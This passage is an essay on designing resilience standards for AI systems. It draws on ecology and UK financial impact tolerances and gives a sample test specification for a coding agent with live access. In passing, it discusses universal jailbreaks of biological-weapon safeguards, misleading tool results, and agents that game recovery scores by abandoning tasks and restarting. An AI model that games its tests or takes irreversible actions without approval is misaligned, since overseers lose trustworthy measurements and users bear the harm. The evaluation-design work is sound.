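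The third premise is the weakest. Testers can create a situation that is new to the agent. Lassiter and Bent describe two kinds of disruptive event, one that uses up resources the agent needs and one for which the agent has no established way of deciding what to do. The second kind forces the agent to make a new plan. But the tester has still imagined the situation, and an agent that copes with ten such situations may fail when something happens that no tester imagined.

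### The case for separate quantities

1. The properties are distinct, and one can improve while another gets worse.
2. A single word for all of them lets people claim more than they have measured.
3. A list of separate figures can still produce a verdict.

A standard should therefore name each quantity and drop "resilience" as something to score.

Ecology provides evidence for the first premise. *Quantifying resilience of multiple ecosystem services and biodiversity in a temperate forest* compared resistance, recovery and net change. When a sudden disturbance came on top of lasting pressure, resistance and recovery were negatively correlated in most cases, so a combined score could have hidden important changes. Resistance and net change usually rose together under those conditions, but this correlation generally disappeared when the sudden disturbance came alone, so it doesn't justify dropping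 either measure to save effort.

Some writers defend the word "resilience" itself. Newton, in *Biodiversity Risks of Adopting Resilience as a Policy Goal*, warned that pursuing resilience could lead people to prefer ecosystems that are stable in a degraded state. Sinclair (2016), in *Getting the Best out of "Resilience" as a Conservation Policy Goal*, replied that even an ill-defined term encourages policymakers to think deeply about ecosystems. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond measure?* (2015) adds that a few measurements can hinder deeper understanding. These are good reasons to keep the word in speeches and the titles of standards, but they don't help an assessor decide whether a product passes.

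Researchers also often use the word loosely. *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research* found that only 21.9 per cent of the papers it reviewed defined resilience, and that 20 per cent addressed both resistance and recovery. Hodgson, McDonald and Hosken (2015) recommend considering the two together as measurable parts of resilience. Their proposal leaves tolerance and adaptation off the list.

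The hardest question for this position is how a list yields a pass or a fail. If one product recovers faster and another withstands more, the list alone doesn't show which is better. The reply is that a standard can set a minimum for each item and fail any product that misses one. This gives a clear verdict without anyone having to decide how many minutes of faster recovery would make up for one more false reading.

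Separate minimums make a good product more likely to be rejected. A product with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77 per cent chance of passing all five. To have a 95 per cent chance overall, it needs about a 99 per cent chance on each test. Achieving that requires either more trials or minimums set a little below what a good product normally achieves. A strict minimum also rejects a product that is excellent in four respects but just short in the fifth. That is reasonable if the fifth is tolerance of an attack that could kill people, but harsh if it is a recovery that took 31 minutes instead of 30.

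### What decides between them

Separate minimums are the best form for a standard. Which ones should be strict depends mainly on whether people can undo the harm, whether testers know the range of disturbances, and whether conditions change faster than anyone retests the system.

A recovery deadline can be the main requirement when the harm is reversible, because a shorter failure usually does less damage. If the harm is irreversible, a standard should put tolerance first and should not let recovery, however fast, make up for a failure.

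When testers can list the likely disturbances, they can test the system against each one and measure resistance and tolerance directly. When they can't, the standard has to rely more on limits on what the system may do under any circumstances, and on the provider's ability to respond.

How long a test result stays useful depends on how quickly new attacks appear. Suppose that a new attack gets past a safeguard every three months on average, at random times, and that the developer closes every gap a test reveals. The safeguard would have an open gap about 75 per cent of the time with one test a year, and about 15 per cent of the time with monthly tests.

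The answers differ for three kinds of system:

| | Grid controller | Chatbot's safeguards against biological weapons | Coding agent with live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the harm? | Inefficient routing, yes; a blackout's effects, no | No | Often, if backups exist |
| Do testers know the disturbances? | Most faults, fewer attacks | No | Partly |
| Do conditions outpace retesting? | Rarely | Yes | Often |
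| Strictest minimum | Tolerance | Tolerance | No irreversible actions |
| Next in importance | Return speed | Provider's speed of response | Return speed |

**Grid controller.** Suppose the operator lets the grid assistant switch lines itself instead of advising a dispatcher. Tolerance then matters most, because power comes back after a blackout, but someone who depended on an electric ventilator may have died. Testers can also measure tolerance unusually well in this case. With 65 meters, there are 43,680 sets of three that could report false values, so a simulator running one trial a second could try them all in about 12 hours. Trying every set of seven would take 22 years, and longer if the simulator also varied the false values, so for larger sets testers have to search for weak combinations instead of trying them all.

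A recovery deadline is useful for smaller errors that leave the grid running inefficiently. The controller also needs people who can take over from it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that a fallback that exists on paper but has no resources behind it is not a control. By that standard, dispatchers who no longer practise taking over are not a fallback. New power lines and plants change the grid, but the operator knows about them in advance and can retest the controller before connecting them.

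**Safeguards against biological weapons.** Because the harm is irreversible, return speed should carry no weight in the release decision. The standard should mainly require that a universal jailbreak take a lot of effort to find, as measured by testers who are free to invent new attacks. A fast response by the developer should come second, because it can't stop the first attacker.

A rich enough attacker will still succeed under any finite minimum, which is a fair objection to setting one and a reason to have other barriers outside the chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists screening systems that flag dangerous genetic sequences before anyone can order them. A leaked answer still cannot be taken back, but such barriers could prevent the attack that might follow. If a government finds these barriers weak, it should demand a higher minimum from the chatbot.

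Much of what a coding agent does is easy to reverse because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. But an agent with access to live systems might also delete customers' data, send a password to an outsider or make a payment. Whether these actions can be reversed depends largely on the company that uses the agent. If the company backs up its database every night, it loses at most a day's work when the agent deletes it, and requiring a person to approve payments can stop a bad one before it happens.

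The strictest minimum requirement should be that the agent takes no irreversible action without approval. For other errors, a good measure is how quickly the system returns to normal, since a ten-minute website outage usually does less harm than a day-long one. Testers know some of the disturbances the agent will face, such as failing tools and misleading documents, but the software around it may change every week. A test result should lapse whenever the provider changes the model or the company gives it new permissions.

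### Whether to test adaptation before release

Before release, an assessor can test part of the provider's ability to adapt. In a drill, the assessor would reveal an attack of a kind the provider had not seen, time the repair, and check whether new attacks of that kind did less harm. The assessor would also repeat the earlier tests, in case the repair had broken something else.

A successful drill shows that the provider adapted once, when its staff expected a problem and the assessor was watching. The same provider might respond much more slowly two years later, after half the team had left. An assessor can also check for things that should make adaptation possible, such as good records and a tested way to go back to an earlier version, although a provider may keep excellent records and never read them. *Do we practice what we preach?* points out that people can observe such properties at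 any time but can only infer the resulting capacities.

Standards should therefore address most of adaptation through duties on the provider after release. The AI Act requires providers to report and correct failures, and a standard should add a repair deadline and require proof that the same disturbance now does less harm. Some adaptation is also beyond any single provider's control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adaptation measures as changes to societal systems that make them less vulnerable to future shocks, and no product test can measure those changes.

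If an AI system's first failure could be catastrophic, a promise to learn from failure shouldn't count towards approval, and the provider should have to meet the minimum for tolerance before anyone uses the system.

### Training to a single score

Developers would have good reason to optimise whatever score they needed to sell a product. If that score measured return speed, the maker of a coding agent could have it abandon its task and restart at the first sign of trouble. The agent would be back to normal in seconds, but the user would have to do the work again.

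Scoring tolerance would encourage developers to build safeguards that recognise only the attacks in the test, or that block every question about biology. If the standard scored adaptive capacity, a developer could delay an easy repair until after the first trial so that the second showed a large improvement.

Averaging the measures would not help much, because a high score on one property could offset a low score on another, as with the averaged ratios in the household-robot benchmark. A developer will usually improve whichever score is easiest to raise, and that is unlikely to be tolerance of skilled attackers.

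Separate minimums prevent developers from offsetting a low score on one test with a high score on another, but developers could still train to pass each test by a small margin. Assessors can make this harder by keeping the test disturbances secret, replacing them regularly, and also testing ordinary usefulness. Developers would still have an incentive to game the tests, so a standard should let assessors add a test when they find a new way of gaming the old ones.

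### Impact tolerances in British finance

UK financial regulators have several years of experience with a similar problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, require firms to identify their important services, such as payments. Firms must set an *impact tolerance* for each service, which is the most disruption it may suffer. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

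Despite its name, an impact tolerance is closer to a recovery deadline than to what ecologists call tolerance, because it limits the effect of a disturbance rather than its size. Firms have to express it as a length of time and can add other measures, such as a minimum share of normal capacity.

To set the limit, a firm assumes that the service has already failed and ignores the cause and its probability. It then considers longer and longer outages until one would endanger the firm or the financial system. If that happens after five days, the limit can be no longer than five days. The limit also applies at the busiest times. One service may need two limits, because the regulators protect different people. In the PRA's example, an outage at a firm that holds securities for investment managers might threaten its customers after six hours and the firm itself after eight. The firm can then work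 to the shorter limit.

Firms examine tolerance in the ecologists' sense when they test themselves. They can make a scenario harder by removing more staff or equipment, or by removing them for longer, and the PRA expects them to include scenarios in which they will probably exceed the limit. Firms that change their operations more often should also test more often, because changes may cause incidents. Of the 33 incidents Barclays reported from January 2023 to January 2025, it attributed 12 to changes in technology.

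Early reviews found that firms had chosen very different limits. *What will operational resilience look like going forward?* (Mackinnon, 2022) reported that limits for CHAPS, a UK payment system, ranged from two days to two weeks across some firms. Some variation is reasonable, since a large bank's failure would do more damage than a small one's, but a sevenfold difference for the same service suggests that at least some firms were guessing. The PRA planned to make firms justify their figures.

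Later reviews found progress in setting limits but weaknesses in testing. FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) praises firms' progress but says many would struggle to stay within their limits after a severe cyberattack or a major supplier failure. Covington's *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026) reports that some firms had claimed, without evidence of enough testing, that they could recover from any scenario. Gerken and Wallis (2026), in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, told banks to improve their tests and not to rely only on suppliers' assurances. AI providers could be expected to make similar claims under a standard that let them assess themselves.

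The limits also don't measure how often a service fails. Nine banks and building societies had at least 158 failures totalling 803 hours in about two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025). That is about five hours per failure, so a bank with a limit of one day could fail many times without exceeding it. Barclays listed 15 incidents that affected customers directly, excluding the large outage of 31 January 2025. These totalled 93 hours, but the longest lasted 19 hours.

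Measuring a failure by how long it lasts can also hide how severe it is. On the first day of the January outage, 95 per cent of attempts to log in to Barclays' app and online banking succeeded, but 56 per cent of the payments customers then tried to make failed, so a test that counted only log-ins would have made the fault look minor.

This problem is more serious for AI, which can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby describes a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the lender takes on a new type of customer. The service never goes down, so it never exceeds a limit on outage time. Shelby wants firms to set a minimum level of correctness as well. The PRA's rules already partly cover this, because they don't treat a service as within its limit if it continues without sufficient integrity. To apply this to AI, a firm would have to decide in advance how many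 wrong answers amount to a failure.

The comparison with finance is weakest on irreversible harm. Barclays expected to pay its customers £5 million to £7.5 million for inconvenience and distress, but no payment could make up for a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. Banks also share the losses when they fail, whereas a misused chatbot may mainly harm people who have no connection with its developer. Regulators should therefore set the limits for the most dangerous uses themselves. The part of the financial system most worth copying is that a firm decides how much harm is too much before it designs the test.

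### A sample specification

The specification below is for a coding agent that maintains a company's website. The tester runs the agent on a copy of the live system, with the same tools, permissions and backups that the company will use. The numbers are illustrative.

| Property | Test | Minimum (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal behaviour | 100 ordinary maintenance tasks | Completes 85 |
| Resistance | The same tasks, with one tool failing half the time | Completes 75 |
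| Return speed | 100 trials, each with a reversible fault that takes the website down | In 95 trials, the website is back within 30 minutes of the fault and stays up for two hours |
| Tolerance | Up to three misleading tool results at once; three specialists search for the worst combination for 40 hours each | No irreversible action |
| Compliance | 100 tasks in which the agent lacks a permission it needs | Stops or asks in all 100 |
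| Provider's adaptation | A drill with a kind of attack the provider has not seen | Within five working days, at least halves the attack's success rate and passes the other tests again |

Before testing, the company and the assessor list the irreversible actions, such as deleting data that has no backup, sending passwords outside the company, making payments and publishing customers' details. The agent fails if it takes any of these actions without approval in any test. A run in which the agent never recovers counts as a failed trial, and a high result on one measure can't make up for a low result on another.

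The results expire after 90 days, or earlier if the provider changes the model or the company changes the agent's tools or permissions. After release, the provider has to report every irreversible action within two days and add the disturbance that caused it to the next round of tests.

Even if the agent takes no irreversible action in 400 trials, the true rate under the same conditions could be about 0.7 per cent. At 1,000 tasks a month, that would mean seven such actions. The company should therefore also withhold any permission that the agent doesn't need, starting with the power to delete backups.
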